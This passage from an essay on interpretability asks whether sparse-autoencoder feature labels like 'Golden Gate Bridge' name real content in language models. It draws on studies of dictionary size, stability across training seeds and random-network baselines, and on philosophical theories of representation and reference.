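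A small dictionary can also miss information. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added feature helped the smaller dictionary rebuild activations, it had supplied missing information, and if it made the result worse, it had duplicated something already there.

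Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's average error was 0.59 higher than usual, twice the increase for the larger dictionary. Even if every label in the smaller dictionary were accurate, the labels would not be a full inventory of the model.

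The hardest case for labels is a large dictionary that combines things the model keeps apart. Suppose a network represents "blue" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square produces the vector (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each rebuilds this vector with two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single "blue square" feature, pointing diagonally between the two, rebuilds it equally well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so with three colours and three shapes, training favours nine combined features over six simple ones if the dictionary has room for them, even though the network has no unit for blue squares.

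Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four components on average. A feature labelled "Albert Einstein" broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

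"Albert Einstein" may still accurately describe when the feature is active, but the further assumption that the model has a single item for Einstein may be false. The model may instead have several items that occur together when he comes up. The experiment doesn't settle this. The components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, with the same general bias towards short descriptions.

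The same doubt applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which comes from a dictionary of more than 33 million features. It could be a sum of directions for bridges, San Francisco and famous landmarks. Such a sum would respond weakly to Alcatraz and similar bridges, as this feature does, but a feature for the bridge alone might do the same if it overlapped with neighbouring features.

### Training the same dictionary twice

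Changing only the seed, which sets the random starting values, is a stricter test than changing the size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order with different seeds. The features come out in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity.

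A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 allows a gap of about 46 degrees. Even by this fairly generous standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and two dictionaries four times as large for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in just one dictionary.

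Some of the features without a match were easy to label. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well it picked out the right passages. Its partner in the other dictionary was active on letters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of 0.10. So a good label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

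But the percentages depend heavily on the setup. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the ReLU design and sparsity penalty described earlier were more stable than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

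Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear when a dictionary is trained again. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they measured the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

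Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

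As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The dictionaries seem to have used different axes to describe that region. A point at (0.87, 0.5) on one pair of axes is at (1, 0) when the axes are turned by 30 degrees. Both features are active in the first description and only one is active in the second, though the point hasn't moved. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data where they knew the true directions, and the SAEs found the right region but not the individual directions.

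This also explains how two dictionaries can perform equally well with different contents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same mismatch. The evidence is mixed on whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is stable. It responds to a broad concept in many languages, as stable features typically do, but it comes from a very large dictionary, and large dictionaries have less in common with each other. Anthropic could find out by training the dictionary again and seeing whether the feature reappears.

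### What the tool assumes about concepts

An SAE's design also affects which concepts it can separate. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each common design works well only if the model arranges concepts in a certain way. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction and differ only in length, at about 1, 3 and 5. A boundary at 2 separates the weakest from the other two, and a boundary at 4 separates the strongest, but no single boundary isolates the middle one. A researcher who read only the labels might conclude that the model had no unit for the middle concept.

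TopK is limited in a different way because it uses the same number of features for every token, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to vary. Whether a statement is true may need only one dimension, while the days of the week need at least two. Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on toy data, real activations and large natural datasets, and found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A new design that allowed for both problems recovered some of the missing concepts. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) relaxed one constraint on the encoder at a time and found that even the way features overlap depends partly on the design.

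The days of the week are an example of a more general problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as temperature, age, colour or weekday. The model's activations fell along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, with similar values close together. When they moved the activations gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the curve affects what the model does.

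An SAE can describe a curve only with straight directions. It can use a small group of features whose joint activations give the position on the curve, or it can give each stretch of the curve its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times. They suggest that dictionaries differ between seeds partly because there are many equally valid ways to cover the same curve.

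A feature labelled "Wednesday" might then be like a mark on a thermometer labelled "15 degrees". The label is accurate, but the mark represents 15 degrees only as part of the whole scale. Someone who studied each feature separately could label all of them correctly and still miss that the model has a single variable for the day of the week.

### Neurons as the model's own units

Neurons avoid some of these problems because the model computes with them directly. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, so they don't depend on that network's random seed. Their drawback is polysemanticity, which led Anthropic (2023) to conclude that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Several studies from 2026 challenge that conclusion. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations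 can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

Cammarata began with InceptionV1, the early image model in which researchers had found the most famous polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions that had the same size and training data but used later improvements to the architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

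Cammarata audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, one neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on steam engines and other voyages.

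In a companion study, Tigges and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons in a related model could predict the neurons' behaviour. Given only a description, a language model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero, which raised the related model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

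That last result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, counting the neurons needed in each to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full account of one prediction might therefore need hundreds of thousands of labels, though this doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to label.

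In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

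One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably call it polysemantic, and an automatic description written from the inputs didn't mention "John" at all. The neuron has a single effect on the output, which is to promote the name, but the name refers to a program in one case and a person in the other.

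In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

These results make it harder to argue that labels can only describe the tool. A neuron is certainly part of the model, but that doesn't guarantee that it has a content of its own. The labeller still has to decide whether steam engines are noise for the *Titanic* neuron. The image models also suggest that feature splitting isn't always an artefact. When Cammarata made the network larger, several car neurons replaced the single one in the network itself. "Car" is still a good label for the neuron in the small network.

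### Whether there has to be one right set of units

The hope of finding canonical units depends on what Lewis Smith, who worked at Google DeepMind, called the strong feature hypothesis. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he accepts that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. But he doubts that a network consists entirely of such features, so that a complete list of them would explain everything it computes.

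He argues, in part, that a system can behave as if it held a belief that it doesn't store anywhere. He borrows an example from Dennett, in which a programmer complains that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description may be true and useful, but the program contains no such rule. The habit comes from many other parts working together. If language models have habits like this, a search for the matching feature will either fail or find a direction that only correlates with the habit.

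Smith's argument counts against a complete list of features, but not necessarily against individual ones. The board directions in Othello-GPT are still good candidates for having content, even if much of what the model does doesn't correspond to a distinct feature.

Content also doesn't seem to need a unique set of units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on interpretability and philosophy, take the pluralist view that a mechanism has many legitimate levels of description. A surgeon divides the heart into chambers and valves, while a cell biologist divides it into muscle cells. Both are correct, and the left ventricle is real even though it is made of muscle cells. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet could have both a broad "San Francisco" feature and the eleven narrower ones that replaced it in the largest dictionary.

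Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined measure of how faithfully an explanation fits a model. This view seems compatible with pluralism, since explanations at several levels could all fit well.

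Pluralism still excludes some divisions. A butcher can cut a cow into brisket, sirloin and so on, but these divisions don't explain how the cow walks, and being tender is not the sirloin's function. An SAE feature could likewise be easy to recognise and useful to the person who named it without doing anything as a unit.

Views that treat labels as useful descriptions still face part of this problem. On Egan's view, a gloss must apply to a real vehicle, and a feature that isn't a working part of the model wouldn't be one. Dennett's view requires less, because two dictionaries could capture two real patterns in the same activations.

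### Which kinds of instability matter

If a larger dictionary splits a feature, the old label can still report meaning, provided the model uses the narrower features together for some purpose. If a second run misses a feature, that alone is weak evidence against it, because two runs can find different features that are all real parts of the model. The Supreme Court feature might be a real part of the model that one SAE happened to find. Researchers could test this by removing the feature and checking whether the model got worse at writing citations.

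Different runs may instead divide the same region along different axes. If "Wednesday" on one run becomes "midweek" and "the day after Tuesday" on the next, and nothing in the model favours either division, then there is no good reason to think any single feature has a content of its own, though the region as a whole may have one. Training could have selected the circle of weekdays for keeping track of the day without selecting any particular way of dividing it. A label for one feature would then project a separate unit onto the model, though "day of the week" could be a correct report about the group.

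A label also fails to report meaning if the model never uses the combination of neurons it names. In 2019, Cammarata and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image model appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination, so the label "car" was wrong even though the pattern of activity was real.

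Researchers could test the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a similar way. Suppose they found directions for "bridge" and "San Francisco" that added up to most of it. If later parts of the model responded to each direction separately, one making words about bridges more likely and the other words about the city, the model might have no unit for this particular bridge. But if some later part responded only when both were present, and made the model more likely to give 1937 as the opening year, the model would be using the combination. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend this general approach of treating an explanation as an estimate and testing it against definite alternatives. They also warn that some questions about a network may be unidentifiable, because the available data fit more than one answer. If every experiment on the bridge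 feature fit both a single unit and a sum, the label could still be useful, but there would be no evidence that it named a single part of the model.

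## What a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature would refer to

Even if experiments like these showed that the bridge feature is a working part of Claude 3 Sonnet and has content, the label could still name the wrong content. It is also unclear which content the label names. Templeton and colleagues expand the label to "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", which are pieces of text, but someone who chatted with Golden Gate Claude would probably have said that the feature was about a bridge.

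### Five possible contents

There are at least five candidates:

1. The bridge itself. The feature's activity is correct if the input names, describes or shows that bridge.
2. Mentions of the bridge. It is correct if some words in the text refer to the bridge.
3. Contexts of the name. It is correct if the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" occurs at this point or is likely to.
4. San Francisco landmarks. It is correct if the input concerns any of the city's famous sights.
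5. An instruction to produce words about the bridge. An instruction can't be correct or mistaken, but later layers can carry it out or fail to.

All of these except the instruction concern the input, so researchers could tell them apart using inputs that fit some but not others. In the table, "right" means that activity on the input would be correct if the feature had that content, and "wrong" means it would be a mistake. The last column gives the result for the original feature, if there is one.

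| Input | The bridge | Mentions of it | Contexts of its name | San Francisco landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming the bridge in Greek or Korean | Right | Right | Right | Right | Strongly active |
| A photograph of the bridge | Right | Wrong | Right if pictures count as contexts | Right | Active |
| Another San Francisco landmark | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the name is likely to come up | Right | Weakly active |
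| A similar bridge elsewhere | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the name is likely to come up | Wrong | Weakly active |
| A description of the bridge without its name | Right | Right | Right if the name is likely to come up | Right | None reported |
| A theme-park replica, without the original's name | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the name is likely to come up | Wrong | None reported |
| An invented bridge in a novel set in San Francisco | Wrong | Wrong | Right if the name is likely to come up | Right within the story | None reported |
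| A racehorse called Golden Gate Bridge | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | None reported |

The test in other languages rules out a feature for the English phrase alone, but it can't separate these candidates, because each Wikipedia sentence opened with the bridge's name in that language. The five passages that Templeton and colleagues print as examples of strong activity all contain the English name too. One is about a different bridge, which people compare with the Golden Gate because of its colour, so the feature can be strongly active when a text mentions the bridge only in passing.

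The photograph is more informative because it contains no words that could refer to the bridge. It is evidence against the view that the feature refers to mentions of the bridge, at least if a mention has to be in words. It is weaker evidence against the view that the feature refers to contexts where the bridge's name tends to appear, since photographs of the bridge often appear next to its name.

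A racehorse named Golden Gate Bridge would be the best test of whether the feature follows the name or the bridge. Researchers would need to introduce the horse before using its name, because the model reads from left to right. In "Golden Gate Bridge won by a length", nothing before "won" shows that the name belongs to a horse, so the feature could be active at "Bridge" even if it follows the bridge.

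*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests the simpler check of searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature is active on it. This wouldn't distinguish between the candidates, because the phrase nearly always refers to the bridge. But if the feature were often inactive, that would be evidence against all four candidate contents that concern the input.

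### The horse and the cow at night

The feature's weak activity on other landmarks and bridges could be mistakes, or the feature's content could be broader than its label. Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to explain content by correlation. On the simplest such theory, associated with Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it carries information about.

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen explain the difficulty to interpretability researchers with an example usually credited to Jerry Fodor. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this person's "horse" state represents horses, or cows at night, so it is correct. The theory can turn any apparent mistake into a correct representation by adding the mistake's cause to the content with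 an "or". This is called the disjunction problem.

A feature can raise the same problem. Suppose an image model has a direction for horses that sometimes activates for a cow in a dark photograph. A researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find horses and a few cows, and might call the feature polysemantic. But it could represent only horses and sometimes activate by mistake. Wentworth and Petersen point out that a method that looks for a direction active if and only if a horse is present would miss this one. Similarly, if a "coffee" feature is also active on "coffin", the activation might be a mistake about the topic or a correct response to the first few letters.

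Petersen adds a complication for language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, people will say it has made an error. But if it is continuing a text by someone who believes this, it may be predicting the next words very well, and so making no mistake at its own task.

Their dialogue offers teleosemantics as a solution. If training had selected the direction for responding to horses, then its activating on a cow would be a malfunction. Wentworth doesn't necessarily accept this account of function, but thinks it at least addresses error, unlike correlation.

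A reader who commented on the dialogue thinks functions are unnecessary, because an error will show up in the predictions that follow. If someone takes the cow for a horse and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, seeing a cow shows they were wrong. If they instead think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, their state may represent exactly "horse or cow at night". The commenter also wants a theory to allow that people can mistake a comet for a star, even though the difference didn't particularly matter to their ancestors' survival.

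This reply works well for language models, because they constantly make predictions that the text confirms or contradicts. The test with the Lisbon bridge relies on the same idea, and the model's confidence would matter there too. If the model split its prediction between San Francisco Bay and Lisbon's river, the Tagus, instead of confidently predicting the Bay, the feature's content might be something like "one of the famous red suspension bridges". But predictions are checked only against the text, so a model that correctly predicted a writer's false statement about the bridge would count as making no error.

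### How much of the activity fits the label

An account of what the bridge feature refers to has to explain error, because most of the feature's activity seems not to fit the label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* observes that Anthropic's own scoring rates the text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

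Counting activations may exaggerate how poorly a label fits, because strong activations have more effect on the model's behaviour. A commenter suggests weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature activates 10 times at a strength of 10 on text about the bridge and 90 times at a strength of 0.5 on other text. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but it fits 100 of the 145 units of total activity, or about 69%. The weighted figure is a fairer measure of how well the label describes the feature's influence, but it doesn't show whether the weak activations are mistakes.

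Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes of weak activity, which have different implications for the feature's content. The strength of the activity might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant. In that case, weak activity on a passage about Alcatraz need not be a mistake, just as a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry. Or the feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, which would favour a broader content, such as San Francisco landmarks.

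The cause might also be interference between directions that aren't exactly at right angles. The model itself would then be activating the feature on the wrong passages, which would be a real error about the bridge. If the sparse autoencoder had instead failed to separate the model's features cleanly, the error would be the autoencoder's.

Some of these explanations are testable. For example, researchers could collect passages where the feature reaches a tenth of its maximum activation and count how often the bridge comes up in the next few sentences. If the bridge came up steadily more often at higher activations, the confidence explanation would look plausible. If it almost never came up except at the highest activations, the weak activity would need another explanation.

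### What a history of selection leaves open

Teleosemantics can rule out some contents, but it often leaves more than one. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates this with dragonflies. Certain dragonfly neurons are silent until a small target moves across the insect's view in a particular direction. Their activity sends the dragonfly after the target, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. Artiga assumes for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. A mosquito then seems the natural candidate for what the neurons represent, but they might also represent a pattern of light on the eye, a small dark object or something nutritious, since successful catches involved these too and each helps explain why evolution kept the neurons.

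Artiga distinguishes two kinds of this indeterminacy. In the horizontal kind, the candidates are at different points on the causal path to the neurons, such as the mosquito and the light it reflects onto the eye. In the vertical kind, they are properties of the same thing, such as being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics helps with the horizontal kind because it focuses on whatever uses the signal. The dragonfly's motor system succeeds when it catches food, and it succeeded in the past because a mosquito was in the right place. The light on the eye helped produce the signal, but it doesn't explain why flying in that direction led to a meal. The theory therefore rules out the light pattern, but not "small", "nutritious" or "not poisonous", because the meal depended on all of them.

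The bridge feature is also at the end of a causal path. People see the bridge and write about it, and their text activates the feature. Later layers of the model use the feature, so on Millikan's theory its content would depend on what made this use successful during training. In pre-training, success means predicting the next token, which requires the text to continue as text about the bridge usually does, but not necessarily to be true. So although the dragonfly's content on this theory is the mosquito, out in the world, the feature's content seems to be in the text, at mentions of the bridge or contexts where its name occurs.

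The feature's content might still be about the actual bridge for either of two reasons. The model might predict successfully because it tracks the situation, as Othello-GPT does. Or fine-tuning might reward answers for being true, although the 2026 ICML paper argues that it rewards agreement with people's beliefs.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns for words, and concludes that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. This conclusion supports the idea that training on text gives states content about text. But Mallory began with Word2Vec, an early method for producing embeddings, according to the Umeå University abstract for a talk with the same title. Word2Vec learns a single fixed list of numbers for each word, while the bridge feature's activity changes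 with the passage, and a photograph can also activate it. Mallory also distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so the conclusion about embeddings may not apply to features.

Mallory also classes embeddings as what Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct a response to it at the same time. A hen calling her chicks to food tells them both that there is food and that they should come. If the bridge feature is like this, its content could include both an instruction to produce words about the bridge and one of the other four candidates.

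History does rule out some odd disjunctions. Fodor complained that teleosemantics can't distinguish "mosquito" from "mosquito or pellet". Artiga replies that there were no pellets in the circumstances that shaped the dragonfly's neurons, so Fodor might as well have said "mosquito or flying pig". Excluding such artificial categories is a general problem in philosophy, and no theory of content should have to solve it alone. A similar reply would exclude "the bridge or a racehorse of the same name", if the training data included no such horse. It wouldn't exclude Alcatraz, which people have written about a great deal. If the feature's weak activity helped the model predict text about Alcatraz, training would have tended to preserve that activity, which makes the broader content more plausible.

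Artiga thinks that a good theory should choose one content, and proposes a new version of teleosemantics to do so. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a state can have several contents at once. Some philosophers think the state that moves the frog's tongue represents a speck, because specks trigger it. Others think it represents an insect, because the frog's response is useful only if the speck is an insect. Bergman would accept both, so if the frog snaps at a pellet, its state would be right about the speck and wrong about the insect.

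A state can still represent only contents that its history supports and that are consistent with each other, so the frog's state couldn't represent both that there is an insect and that there isn't. Bergman also has to give up the idea that being correct is the same as being true, because philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing and the frog's state is only partly correct.

On this view, when the bridge feature activates on a passage about Alcatraz, the activation could be correct as a representation of a San Francisco landmark and incorrect as a representation of the bridge. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would then report only part of the feature's content. This seems more plausible than requiring one short English phrase to capture the content exactly, but it means that the question of whether a particular activation was a mistake may have two answers.

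### This bridge and no other

The Golden Gate Bridge is a particular object, unlike mosquitoes and specks, which are kinds of thing. If another planet had an exact duplicate of the bridge, and people there wrote the same sentences about it, Claude's feature would respond to their texts exactly as it does to ours. No test input could therefore show which bridge the feature refers to. If it refers to ours, that must be because of how the feature came about.

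Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives a history of this kind for the names in a model's output, based on Kripke's account. In that account, a person joins the chain of speakers who pass on a name by intending to use it as earlier speakers did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, and argues that they don't need any here. The intention matters because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Training does this for a model by making it use words as its training texts do. People don't form a new intention each time they say a familiar name either. They only have to avoid intending to use it differently.

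Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words the same way their training texts do. Models learn from statistics about where words occur, which may not be how people learn, and a model that can't see can't look at a beach ball and call it red. The objection about sight is weaker for models like Claude that take images.

Green agrees that the words in a model's output refer, but for a different reason. Green thinks language models are sensitive enough to grammar for their words to keep their ordinary meanings. A person with some sensitivity to Swahili grammar who says "Mbwa anabweka" has used words about a dog, even without knowing that the sentence means "the dog barks". Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not contain any words.

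Neither argument applies directly to features, because both concern words that people already use. "Golden Gate Bridge" referred to the bridge long before Claude existed, and the name can keep that reference when Claude produces it. But no community has used direction 31,164,353 to refer to anything, and the direction has no grammar. Even if every name in Claude's output refers to something, the features that helped produce those names might not refer to anything.

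Koch also discusses a theory that is easier to adapt, Gareth Evans's view that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. A feature would similarly refer to the main source of the information the model uses when the feature is active. For the bridge feature, this information would include the bridge's colour, location and history, and most of it came from the bridge through people who saw it or read about it. The feature could then refer to this bridge even though it is weakly active on others, just as a tourist who mistakes another bridge for the Golden Gate is still thinking of the Golden Gate. But Evans was writing about people's beliefs, so anyone adapting his view would have to explain why a feature's information can play the same role.

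Some features may have no main source. Green considers a model trained on text about two men called Aristotle, the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Context would usually show which man the name in its output referred to, but sometimes there might be no fact of the matter. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel seems similar. It has a clear effect on the output, but there is no single John it refers to.

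In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly raises a different worry about the link between a model and its sources. Kelly describes training as a kind of compression that preserves patterns recurring across many texts but loses the connections between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model can therefore write a sentence in the style of a citation without basing it on any particular source.

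On Kripke's account, a person can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without remembering where they heard of him. Claude might likewise refer to the Golden Gate Bridge even if nothing in the model records which texts its information came from. Kelly's argument would be a more serious problem for a label such as "the newspaper report of the bridge's opening", because a feature with that label would have to refer to one of those texts.

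## Whether interpreters read their own concepts into the model

Someone had to choose the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for the feature, whatever the feature refers to. People easily see familiar things in vague shapes, such as faces in clouds, and someone who finds "deception" in a list of passages might be doing the same. Researchers have tested for this by applying their usual methods to untrained networks and checking whether they still get convincing labels.

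### How a language model writes and scores a label

Researchers now use language models for most of the labelling. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the usual procedure to a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL's neurons by Bills and colleagues. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and described what they had in common. Using only this description, a model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text sample. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

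Later studies often give the second model an easier task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. Fifty did, at various strengths, and 50 didn't. The score was the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

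A label's score depends heavily on the test passages. Suppose a feature responds strongly to lighthouses and weakly to buoys, foghorns and compasses. A model that reads only the passages that activate it most strongly would label it "lighthouses", while a labeller that also reads the weaker ones would label it "things that help ships find their way". The table gives the number of correct guesses made with each label.

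| Test passages | "Lighthouses" | "Things that help ships find their way" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that activate the feature strongly | 10 | 10 |
| 40 that activate it weakly | 6 | 34 |
| 50 that don't activate it | 50 | 48 |
| All 100 | 66 | 92 |

If the test had left out the weak passages, "lighthouses" would have scored 60 out of 60 and the broader label 58, so the worse description would have won. Even the score of 66 out of 100 looks better than it is, because calling every passage inactive would score 50.

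Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the procedure to images. They tested each label on five of the images that activated the feature most and five random images, so the test included weakly activating images only by chance. They found that common measures of an SAE's quality, such as how accurately it rebuilds activations, didn't correlate with the label scores or with one another.

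Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. They add that models often write overly broad descriptions, and that a different prompt or model can produce a different label for the same feature.

### Where the labeller's concepts come in

A labeller can only find what is in the text they search. Someone who looked for examples only in shipping news would never learn that the lighthouse feature also responded to traffic lights. Lists of possible labels cause a similar problem. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses an image network trained to recognise scenes such as hangars and airfields. Researchers reported that it had also learned the concept "airplane". Their method compared the part of an image that most activated a neuron with the areas that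 matched each concept on a fixed list. If the neuron was responding to something that wasn't on the list, the method could only return the closest concept on the list.

Philosophers call this the bad lot problem, because the best explanation in a bad lot may still be false. Letting people look at the images and choose their own words avoids the list, but Räz suggests that where we see an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that what a speaker points at doesn't determine what their words mean. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or attached rabbit parts.

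Räz's example is easier to resolve than Quine's, because researchers can show the network a shiny tube without wings but can never show it a rabbit without its attached parts. Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, and building artificial datasets with labels for each object's parts as well as the whole.

Interpreters can also make a model look more human by leaving out the features they can't name. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features and only 200 get good labels. A description of the model based on those 200 would make it seem to use almost entirely human concepts, even if most of its features were unrelated to them. Famous features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are among the easiest to name.

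### Random networks and random dictionaries

If the labelling procedure finds human concepts everywhere, it should also find them in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

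In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Labels for the random copies of the smallest model scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues took a trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That test suggests why random networks do so well. A random network normally gives each token the same starting vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector in the same way every time. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

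$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but z hasn't, so an SAE can still find the few components that were active in the input. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve the input's structure and some evidence that they add to it, but didn't determine which matters more.

One feature from an untrained network was active on "trainers" in a sentence about tennis lessons, a report on medical simulators and an advertisement for running shoes. Part of its label was "people who train others", which is wrong for the shoes. Another feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the labelling model described it as a feature for people or entities with authority over something. This is a clear case of projection, since the feature seems to respond only to the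 string "Stark".

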